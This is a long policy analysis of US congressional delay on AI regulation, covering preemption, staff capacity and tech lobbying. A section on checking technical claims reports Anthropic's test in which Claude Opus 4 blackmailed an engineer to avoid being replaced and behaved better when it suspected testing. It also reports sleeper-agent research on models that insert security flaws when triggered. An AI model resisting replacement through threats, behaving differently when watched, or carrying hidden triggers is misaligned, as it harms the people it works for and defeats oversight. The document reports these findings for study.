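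By November, Republicans were trying again to block state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Their best chance this time was the must-pass defense bill, but they dropped the measure from it in December. Thune called the measure "controversial" and said the two sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

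Trump signed an executive order that month that told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened some states' broadband money, and asked his advisers to draft legislation. The order could pressure states but not repeal their laws. A year later, EPIC, a privacy group, was still fighting the administration over the limits of its power, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported.

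In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a blueprint for a law that would stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, and decide how their own agencies use AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The blueprint was narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but it would still have displaced the state laws that deal most directly with catastrophic risks.

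The June draft was the first serious attempt at a trade. Trahan accepted a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, Obernolte accepted federal audits, incident reports and penalties of up to $1 million a day. Developers would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 24 hours. The draft also included several existing bipartisan bills, including one to establish CAISI permanently in law (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

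The draft satisfied almost nobody. A commission of House Democrats said the same day that it could not support it. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption. NetChoice, a technology industry group, liked much of the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

A package can have less support than its parts. Suppose 65 senators favor audits and 55 favor preemption. Each proposal has a majority, but as few as 20 senators could favor both (65 + 55 − 100). The package can still pass if enough senators care more about the half they want than the half they dislike. Trahan and Obernolte both accepted that tradeoff. Most of their colleagues did not have to, since they could wait for a better offer.

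Part of the disagreement may be about drafting. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, calls the draft the best federal framework so far but argues that its preemption makes it harmful as written. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law, so nobody knows which state laws a court would strike down. Bullock expects that many opponents would accept a bill that clearly replaced only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal equivalents. That would not satisfy critics such as Brad Carson, the president of ARI, who objected to turning a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling".

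Bundling also weakened the whistleblower provisions. Bullock points out that, unlike Grassley's bill, the draft would protect only employees who report violations of federal law. An insider who warned about weak access controls, as Saunders did, might have had no new protection under the draft. Trahan's office said it was open to fixing this, but the fix would still have depended on how the preemption dispute ended.

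Congress could instead pass the popular parts separately. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) recommends this because earlier attempts at a comprehensive privacy law failed over preemption and liability, despite broad agreement that Congress should act. It warns that a "bloated AI bill" would probably fail in the same way. But Boudreaux reported that leaders of both parties responded coolly to the June draft and wanted a more robust solution, not a piecemeal one. They also have little floor time for separate bills, and each popular part that passes alone leaves less to offer in exchange for preemption.

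The FRONTIER Act partly narrowed the package. It left out many of the June draft's subjects but kept the three-year preemption, which later divided its two main sponsors even though they agreed on most of the safety provisions.

### Is delay sometimes the right choice?

Some of the delay is deliberate, because Johnson and Trump wanted to keep the bills off the floor. Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

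There is a respectable case for legislating slowly. The framers of the Constitution made it difficult to pass laws on purpose. James Madison defended the Senate in *Federalist* No. 62 partly because a second chamber would make bad laws harder to pass. A law about a new technology can also be out of date by the time it takes effect, and Congress may take years to correct it. R Street argues that legislators should not try to anticipate every possible harm, and that developers should not have to prove themselves innocent of hypothetical ones.

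Views can also change a lot in a short time. In May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licensing AI developers, and Altman urged Congress to regulate. Two years later, he called requiring approval before release "disastrous". A 2023 licensing law would have locked in a policy that many of its supporters soon abandoned. However, R Street attributes part of this reversal to the new administration's politics, so the reversal is weak evidence that waiting produced better information.

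The June draft is better evidence for patience. Within weeks, reviewers found that its whistleblower section was too narrow and that companies might be able to ignore an auditor's advice, so passing it immediately would have been a mistake. But its sponsors had published it to find such problems and were revising it. Grassley's bill waited a long time for a markup without being improved in this way.

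Supporters of faster action reply that waiting also carries risks. ARI and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Bullock adds that agencies need years to hire experts and learn to supervise a complex industry, so a government that waits for proof of disaster will be unprepared to respond.

The government can regulate AI even when Congress delays. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock criticizes the government for improvising with powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. People who oppose new AI laws because they distrust heavy-handed regulation have reason to worry about this kind of action too. Congress could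 at least specify in a statute what evidence the government needs and how a company can appeal.

Congress could lower the risk of acting too early by making a law temporary. The June draft, for example, would have ended both its preemption and CAISI's authority after three years. But to renew them, Congress would have had to go through the same committees and the same Senate debate again. If it didn't finish in time, states would have regained their power to regulate AI development just as CAISI lost its authority to oversee it.

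## Can legislators check the technical claims they are given?

Members of Congress can usually find someone to explain a technical claim about AI, but checking it is harder because it takes staff who know what evidence to ask for and a company that provides it. Congress has few such staff and no routine access to unreleased models, so members depend on companies, outside evaluators and advocates for their facts. Still, political disagreement has done more than weak technical capacity to keep bills from a vote.

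### What checking a claim involves

A staff member who wants to check a claim about an AI model can start with the design of the experiment: what the researchers told the model, what it was able to do, and what they counted as a failure. The staff member can then ask for missing data, because a company that reports one result, alarming or reassuring, may have run the test many other ways.

The staff member also needs to compare the company's answers with its internal records. House Democrats tried this with OpenAI's August 2026 letter, but they had only a newspaper's account of the internal emails. Finally, someone has to rerun the test on the same model, which the company may never have released.

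Anyone can read a published paper, but test logs and unreleased models belong to the company. Even METR got only limited access when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

### One claim, worked through

At a hearing of the House select committee on China in June 2025, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told Dunn not to worry about AI misusing his bank information, because the company publishes such research. Dunn also asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behavior. Clark said testing for them would probably take a month. Dunn's response was "not sure I feel a lot better", according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi.

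Anthropic had described the blackmail test a month earlier, in its safety report on Claude Opus 4. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it emails from which it could learn that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 percent of runs, even when it read in the emails that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were blackmail and accepting its replacement.

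The result is worrying, but it does not tell a legislator how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. A qualified staff member would ask:

| Question | Why it matters | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| What else could the model have done? | Having only two options may make blackmail more likely | The full instructions and emails |
| How many versions of the scenario did researchers try? | The most dramatic version may not be typical | Results for every version |
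| What happened when nobody planned to replace the model? | Without a comparison, the threat's effect is unknown | Results of the comparison runs |
| Did the model suspect a test? | It might behave differently in real use | Transcripts, including its written reasoning |
| Do other companies' models do the same? | The problem may be industry-wide | The same test, run by an outside evaluator |
| What did executives know before release, and what did they change? | The company may have ignored the result | Internal release reviews, and tests of the released version |

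Days before the hearing, Anthropic published a follow-up study in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7 percent of the runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test. A staff member who had read the study could have suggested that Dunn ask how much passing a safety test proves if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

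Clark's answer about sleeper agents also needed a follow-up. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic and outside researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Testers who never mentioned 2024 could have spent a month on such a model without finding anything wrong.

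A clean test can miss rare misbehavior even when a model has no hidden trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in 300 independent runs is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. A company with 300 clean runs can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent under those conditions. But if people gave the model a million similar tasks a day, a rate just under 1 percent would still mean almost 10,000 failures daily. Before accepting that a company "found nothing", a staff member should ask how many runs the company did and how it chose them.

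### Who in Congress could do this work?

Committee staff would do most of this checking. House committees lost more than a third of their staff in 1995, when a new Republican majority cut Congress's own budget. These counts come from *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023), and are approximate because both reports rely on telephone directories.

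| Year | House committee staff | Senate committee staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,891 | 1,084 |
| 1992 | 2,233 | 1,216 |
| 1994 | 1,947 | 1,094 |
| 1995 | 1,258 | 915 |
| 2010 | 1,508 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 1,178 | 1,194 |

Staffing has recovered on Senate committees but not on House committees, while House leaders' offices have roughly tripled in size since 1977. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which would handle most broad AI legislation, had 88 staff in 2023 to cover AI along with health care, energy and telecommunications. A House member's office averaged 15 people, only about eight of them in Washington.

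Pay makes it hard to recruit people who could otherwise work at an AI company. In 2023 the House capped staff salaries at $212,100. The OpenAI shares that Kokotajlo risked losing were worth about nine times as much, though this is a rough comparison because shares build up over several years.

*State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of senior congressional staff, 54 percent were satisfied that staff had the knowledge and skills to support members, and 81 percent felt overwhelmed by their jobs. About half of the Democrats and 44 percent of the Republicans were considering leaving because of the other party's heated rhetoric. However, the share who were very satisfied with access to nonpartisan expertise rose by 20 percentage points in a year. Only 138 of roughly 2,700 people replied, and the most frustrated may have been the most likely to respond.

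Neither chamber appears to publish an authoritative count of its staff, or of how many have technical training. Fellowships give a rough idea of how few technically trained staff there are. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices, has sent 146 people since 2015, according to *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders*, from Georgetown's McCourt School. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the 2026 group for the whole of Congress. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts 35 former fellows in congressional staff jobs. One of them, in Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, covers subjects including AI, export controls and data center permits.

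Outside funding can create a conflict of interest, because a fellow may work on bills that affect the funder. TechCongress takes no money from companies and says that no single funder provides more than 20 percent of its budget. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risks, was funding AI fellows in Congress through the Horizon Institute. It also reported that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies supporting AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An office that relies on a fellow to judge a company's claims should know who funds that fellow, although neither arrangement proves that a fellow gave biased advice.

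Staff can also ask the Congressional Research Service, which answered about 75,000 individual requests in fiscal 2024. But checking a disclosure requires someone willing to write that a company's evidence does not support its claim, and the service is better placed to explain a debate than to settle one. In 2004 its managers told analysts to be "neutral" in public, which the service's staff took to mean that they should reach no conclusions. Kevin Kosar, a former analyst, recalled managers telling analysts not to end reports with a section called "conclusion", according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. The service has had a new director since 2024, so this may be changing.

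Training more of the existing staff would help them recognize weak evidence. Wilson (2026), of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, asked House appropriators for $1 million to set up an office that would teach members and staff to use new technology. Its purpose would be to help Congress adopt the technology, not to investigate the companies that make it.

### What members learn from hearings

A committee's chair has the most say over who testifies. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of congressional witnesses and classified 755,540 of them at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Government officials made up 25 percent, businesses and their associations about 17 percent, and universities and think tanks 8 percent.

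One study compared what witnesses contributed to House hearings by counting words associated with analysis in testimony from 1997 to 2016. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap between officials and private citizens was about 32 words in a typical testimony of 1,900. The count doesn't measure accuracy, so an insider who plainly describes a broken access control might score lower than a company scientist who gives a sophisticated but misleading account.

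Committees called more officials and researchers when no bill was under discussion, and more unions and trade associations when one was. Saunders testified at an exploratory hearing, when committees seem most interested in learning. Party interests also affect whom committees call. When the president's opponents controlled the House, officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, while researchers' share rose by about two points. If that pattern holds after Democrats take over in January 2027, committees may hear slightly less from CAISI.

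Losing in-house expertise also seems to have reduced the use of outside experts. After Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the share of research witnesses at the two House committees that had relied on it most, including Energy and Commerce, fell by at least 24 percent compared with other committees. Ban and colleagues suggest that committees need knowledgeable staff to find and prepare expert witnesses. Staff cuts in the same year make it hard to isolate the effect of closing the office.

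Members can also use hearings to make speeches. Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* measured grandstanding in 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Online workers chose which of two paragraphs sounded more like grandstanding, and a statistical model then scored about a million statements from 0 to 100. The same member scored 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority, and 1.3 points higher when the other party also held the White House. Those differences are small, and grandstanding barely increased over the period.

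Park's definition of grandstanding includes questions meant to embarrass or attack a witness. A member who confronted a chief executive with an internal email that contradicted the executive's claims might therefore get a high grandstanding score, even though checking those claims requires that kind of question.

Legislators still have an electoral incentive to grandstand. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, found that a one-point rise in a member's grandstanding score was associated with a 0.07-point rise in vote share at the next election, while effective lawmaking had no measurable link to votes. This is only a correlation, and the gain is too small to decide most elections. *Scientists in Congress*, by Ban, Park and You, reports that members of both parties grandstand more when questioning researchers than other witnesses, especially researchers from think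 tanks.

### Has questioning about AI improved?

Some members now ask much more specific questions. In May 2023, shortly before Altman's first appearance in Congress, Hawley said, "I've got to get educated" about AI, according to Michigan Public's *Congress wants to regulate AI*. The Senate's AI forums that year and a later House task force gave members more chances to learn. By September 2026, Hawley was pressing OpenAI on its decision to restart particular tests, and the company's internal records could confirm or refute its answer.

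The June 2025 House hearing was more uneven. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, pointed out that in modern AI "the system itself effectively writes the rules", and asked about the risk of strategic surprise if AI began to do its own research. But Raja Krishnamoorthi, the panel's senior Democrat, used a film clip to illustrate his warning about rogue AI, and much of the discussion was about beating China. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence when there was no time left for a reply. thezvi, who wants Congress to take these dangers more seriously, still thought the hearing was unusually good.

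At the September 2026 hearing on the break-in, Gallego asked about AI communication that people cannot follow and got a specific answer that staff could look up. But nobody from OpenAI was there to testify, and better questions could not make up for that.

These examples suggest that the best questioning has improved, but they don't show that the average has. Park's data end in 2016 and the transcripts for the newer study of researchers end in 2018, before most AI hearings. The subjects of hearings also change with the politics, so a change in subject doesn't necessarily mean that senators understand the technology better or worse. R Street Institute contrasts a 2023 Senate hearing on how to regulate AI with one in May 2025 that Cruz called to find ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain".

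### Did weak capacity hold back the bills?

Bills with technically trained sponsors or staff have also stalled, which suggests that a lack of expertise is not the main obstacle. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Beyer began studying machine learning at a university while in Congress, but none of them has gotten a broad AI bill through the House. TechCongress fellows worked on Senator Ron Wyden's proposals for algorithmic accountability, which did not become law. Fellows also worked on a national privacy law at the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2022. The committee approved a privacy bill that July by 53 votes to 2, but the House never voted on it.

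The evidence that weak capacity has affected the wording of bills is stronger. Outside lawyers found serious problems in the whistleblower provisions and in the preemption section of the June 2026 draft. But these were mostly legal problems, so committees may have needed more lawyers as much as more engineers. The sponsors also asked outsiders for comments, which is not in itself a sign of weak capacity.

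The clearest effect is that legislators depend on outsiders. At the September 2026 hearing, senators got their account of the break-in from METR and their estimates of computing power from Kokotajlo. Both were useful witnesses, but METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, and Kokotajlo was arguing for limits on AI research. A Senate legislative director told Goldschmidt that overloaded staff seek "compromised assistance from private sector entities with conflicted interests".

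More expertise would only partly help legislators check technical claims. An engineer on a committee's staff could have requested the usage records behind Altman's 2024 statement about computing power for safety, but the committee would have needed a subpoena to make OpenAI provide them.

Political will therefore seems scarcer than expertise. In Goldschmidt's survey, 88 percent of Republican staff agreed that polarization had killed otherwise uncontroversial ideas in recent years, and 80 percent of Democratic staff strongly agreed. The House did not need technical expertise to decide whether the Kids Online Safety Act threatened free speech, and the fight over preemption is about who should regulate AI, not how it works.

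Will and capacity are connected, though. Congress sets its own budget, and House leaders chose the cuts of 1995. Weak capacity can also make inaction easier to defend, because members who doubt that AI agents are dangerous can point out that nobody in Congress has verified the claims. If committee staff had examined OpenAI's logs and confirmed the warnings, those members could still have opposed a bill, but they would have had to argue about the remedy instead of the facts.

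## How much of the delay does lobbying explain?

Lobbying by technology companies explains some of the delay, but less than one might expect from their spending. Companies can help stop a bill by persuading the few people who control its schedule. But Congress has passed a law that a large company strongly opposed, failed to pass laws that companies wanted, and let bills stall even when companies barely opposed them. The evidence that lobbying changes the content of bills is stronger than the evidence that it delays them.

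### How companies influence a bill

A company has several ways to influence a bill, and each is most useful at a different point on the path to a vote.

| Channel | How it works | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying | Lobbyists give members and staff arguments, data and news of where other members stand | Before markup, and when leaders choose bills for the floor |
| Election spending | Political groups pay for advertising that helps allies or hurts opponents | Before a member takes a position |
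| Hiring former staff | Companies pay for contacts and knowledge of procedure | When a chair or party leader decides alone |
| Funding research and advocacy | Outside groups supply studies, witnesses and public support | At hearings and in early drafting |
| Offering draft text | Lobbyists write provisions that a member can adopt | Before introduction and at markup |

Money can help people get a meeting. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a 2016 paper by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, describes an experiment they ran with an activist group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told a random selection of offices that the attendees were campaign donors, and told the rest only that the attendees were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told the attendees were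 donors. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed a vote.

Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists' expertise had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

Donations to nonprofits are harder to interpret because companies may give to groups that already agree with them. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues reported in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021) that after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same proposed federal rules as the company, and in similar language. Even if the groups already agree with the company, the money helps them reach officials more often.

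Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help members who already agree with them, by doing work the members' staff have no time for. If that is right, Congress's shortage of staff makes lobbying more valuable. An office without a lawyer who understands AI has good reason to accept a company's draft.

### What companies and their critics spend

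Federal filings show how much an organization spends on lobbying each quarter and which bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each bill. Meta's total therefore covers taxes and data centers as well as child safety.

Meta spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report, gives figures for the first half of the year. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined figure for three AI companies.

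| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million | Digi.no |
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million | Digi.no |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia combined | July–September | About $7.5 million | POGO |

The AI companies' lobbying spending is growing fastest. Google's spending has barely changed in recent years, while the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose 61 percent in a year. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter.

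Trade associations add to the companies' own lobbying. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put first-quarter lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their associations at $20 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports preemption of state AI laws, spent $17.96 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*, but it lobbies for businesses of every kind.

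Groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate had significant funding in the 2026 elections, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums), wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

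Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That is about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on congressional races that Semblen counted in *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

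Much of the AI money went into one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI developers. Public First, which wanted regulation, spent nearly twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending in a safe seat rarely changes who wins, but it may earn the winner's goodwill. In the competitive Senate race in South Carolina, two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on a Republican who lost.

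The threat of spending could matter more than the advertising. A member who watched $8 million go into one House primary might decide not to sponsor a bill, and no filing would record that decision. However, members still proposed stricter bills a month after the election, despite the super PACs. Hashim and colleagues called SAFE and MONITOR the strongest and most comprehensive bills so far.

### Does more money produce better results?

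The most thorough study of the question is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, whose theory of sudden policy change came up earlier, and four other political scientists. They randomly sampled lobbyists from federal disclosure reports and asked each what issue they had most recently worked on. This produced 98 fairly ordinary issues instead of a list of famous fights. They identified the organizations and officials on every side, interviewed more than 300 people, and followed each issue for up to four years between 1999 and 2002.

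Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues. When it did, the change was usually large. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, and the side that made larger campaign contributions did no better. Having more allies among senior government officials predicted success much better.

The authors gave two reasons for the weak link between money and results. Most sides included both rich and poor organizations, so the money was rarely all on one side. Existing policy also reflected earlier victories by wealthy interests, so they only had to spend enough to defend it. A company that has never faced a federal duty of care has the same advantage.

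The effect of lobbying could be larger than the study found, because organizations spend most when they expect to lose. If a company doubles its lobbying budget against a popular bill and only delays it, the money may have worked even though the figures show heavy spending and a poor result.

Later research gives lobbying more weight. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and organized interests. The views of business groups were substantially associated with the outcomes, while those of average citizens had almost no association. Critics replied that average and affluent citizens agree on most proposals, which makes their influence hard to separate. This criticism applies less to the finding about business groups.

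Two studies by Amy McKay are closer to the problem of stalled bills. *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012) provides evidence that lobbyists can block bills. It estimated that a proposal needed about three and a half lobbyists in its favor to offset one against it. *Buying Amendments?* (2020) compared lobbyists' written requests with senators' amendments to the 2010 health care law. Senators were more likely to offer the amendments that lobbyists wanted if those lobbyists had given them money, which is evidence that lobbyists can also shape bills.

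Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) helps explain why companies spend so much on lobbying if it has little effect on whether bills pass. Lobbying only very slightly changed an energy proposal's chance of becoming law, but the average return was above 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

Meta's spending could make sense for the same reason. At its third-quarter rate, the company would spend about $24 million a year on federal lobbying. If a law would cost it $5 billion (an invented figure), lowering the law's chance of passing by half a percentage point would be worth $25 million, enough to cover the year's lobbying. Heavy spending is therefore good evidence that a company has a lot at stake, but it tells us little about the company's influence.

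### Did lobbying stop the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024?

After the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3, opponents could block it in the House without persuading a majority of members. They needed only Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to leave it off the schedule.

Meta and Google both reported lobbying on the Act that year. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects, then a record for the company. NetChoice, a trade group that includes both companies, opposed the bill openly. Meta preferred a different law that would require app stores to get parents' approval before a teenager downloaded an app. As Meta argued, this would have given parents one place to make decisions, but it would also have moved much of the responsibility to Apple and Google.

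The industry was not united, though. Microsoft, Snap and X had endorsed the Act by early 2024. After the sponsors revised the text with X that December, X's owner, Elon Musk, publicly supported it. Musk was then among the most influential people in Republican politics, but Johnson still did not hold a vote. Musk's support should have made more difference if House leaders had only been waiting for a powerful technology company's approval.

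Other opponents had their own reasons. The American Civil Liberties Union brought about 300 high school students to Capitol Hill in July 2024 to lobby against the bill. Some conservatives worried that a Democratic administration would use it against anti-abortion speech. People with no connection to Meta shared Johnson's worry about free speech.

An unrelated dispute had already delayed the Act. In June 2024 the Energy and Commerce Committee canceled a markup of the Act at the last minute because House leaders opposed a privacy bill on the same agenda. Business groups had also lobbied against parts of the privacy bill, so lobbying may have contributed to this delay too.

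Critics of the House leaders pointed to Meta's December 2024 announcement of a $10 billion data center in Louisiana, the home state of Johnson and Scalise, but House leaders had raised objections to the Act months earlier. Proving that Meta influenced the decision would take records of who met the leaders and what those people asked for. Lobbying reports list the chamber a company contacted but not the members, so the public cannot check.

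Lobbying probably made it easier for House leaders to refuse a vote, but there is no good evidence that they would have held one without it. The companies' influence may be more visible in changes to the bill's text. The House first weakened and later dropped the duty of care, the part of the bill most likely to force Meta and Google to redesign their products.

### Bills that passed despite opposition, and bills that stalled without it

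The record only partly supports the idea that lobbying is the main cause of delay. If it were, bills that large companies opposed would stall and bills they accepted would pass.

The clearest exception is the 2024 law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's US business or face a ban. ByteDance had spent more than $8 million on federal lobbying in 2023. TikTok also urged its users to call Congress, and a great many did, but the House committee voted 50 to 0 for the bill the same day. The House passed it a week later, and it became law in April as part of a foreign aid package. But ByteDance was unusually weak for a company of its size, because members of Congress saw it as a national security threat and its American competitors stood to gain from a ban.

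The Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without consent, fits the lobbying explanation better. Meta and Google supported it, and it became law in May 2025. The bill also had a narrow purpose and few opponents in either party, so it might have passed without the companies' support.

Other bills have stalled without much opposition from companies. AI companies are not known to have run a public campaign against Grassley's whistleblower bill, which still went more than a year without a markup. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Companies may have lobbied against some of these bills in private, but that is unlikely to explain all 11 delays, and limited floor time is a simpler explanation.

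The obstacles in Congress that protect companies from new duties have also kept them from getting rid of state laws. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) pointed out that AI chief executives have presented sweeping policy proposals to a Congress that has trouble passing any technology policy. Leading the Future's donors and the Chamber of Commerce want federal law to override state AI laws, but the Senate rejected such preemption 99 to 1 in 2025.

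### Shaping a bill instead of blocking it

A company that wants no federal rules benefits from delay, while one that wants a single national standard may prefer that a bill pass, if its terms are acceptable. Both can say they support regulation while opposing a particular bill, which makes the motives behind AI lobbying harder to judge.

The companies' reasons for wanting a national standard have some merit, since a small developer can afford lawyers for 50 sets of state rules less easily than Google can. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal approach but supported California's SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. According to KQED, Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill. The governor had vetoed a stronger one a year earlier.

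Companies also disagree with each other about details. In Massachusetts, OpenAI objected to the AI provisions in a pending bill and suggested requirements closer to those in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic supported the state Senate's version. Neither company was trying to stop regulation altogether, but their requests would lead to different laws.

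A bill that Anthropic wrote offers the best view of this kind of lobbying. Lawmakers already had the text when Politico made it public on October 16, 2026. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices because policymakers wanted to see its ideas in the form of a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger known as thezvi, reproduces his statement.

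In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic also proposed letting governments block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe and fine developers in proportion to their worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

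The draft made blocking a model harder than that proposal suggested. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These details come from Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

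The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

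Unlike the July version of FRONTIER, the draft would make the government go to court first and would not license evaluators. Evaluators would certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would deny the Commerce Department any power to set safety standards later.

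Hashim found some improvements over FRONTIER, including stronger provisions on companies' security and on automated AI research. Mowshowitz noted that the department could seek a temporary court order without first notifying the developer, which would make an emergency case faster than an ordinary lawsuit. But the government would still need enough evidence to convince a judge, and that evidence might come mainly from the evaluator the company had chosen.

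Cimino defended the court's role as protection against government abuse. Anthropic had a particular reason to worry about that, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw its most advanced models in June. A company can sincerely fear arbitrary government and still propose a rule that serves its business. Whichever motive was stronger, the draft's text protected strongly against abuse but only weakly against a dangerous release.

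Anthropic first described the draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Days later, Cimino said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said the thresholds for blocking a model came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

There is little sign that the draft delayed legislation, because the Senate's talks had stalled before Politico published it. It doesn't seem to have set the terms of the debate either, because SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER all leave stronger state laws in place. But if Politico had not obtained the text, a congressional office could have introduced parts of it without the public knowing who wrote them.

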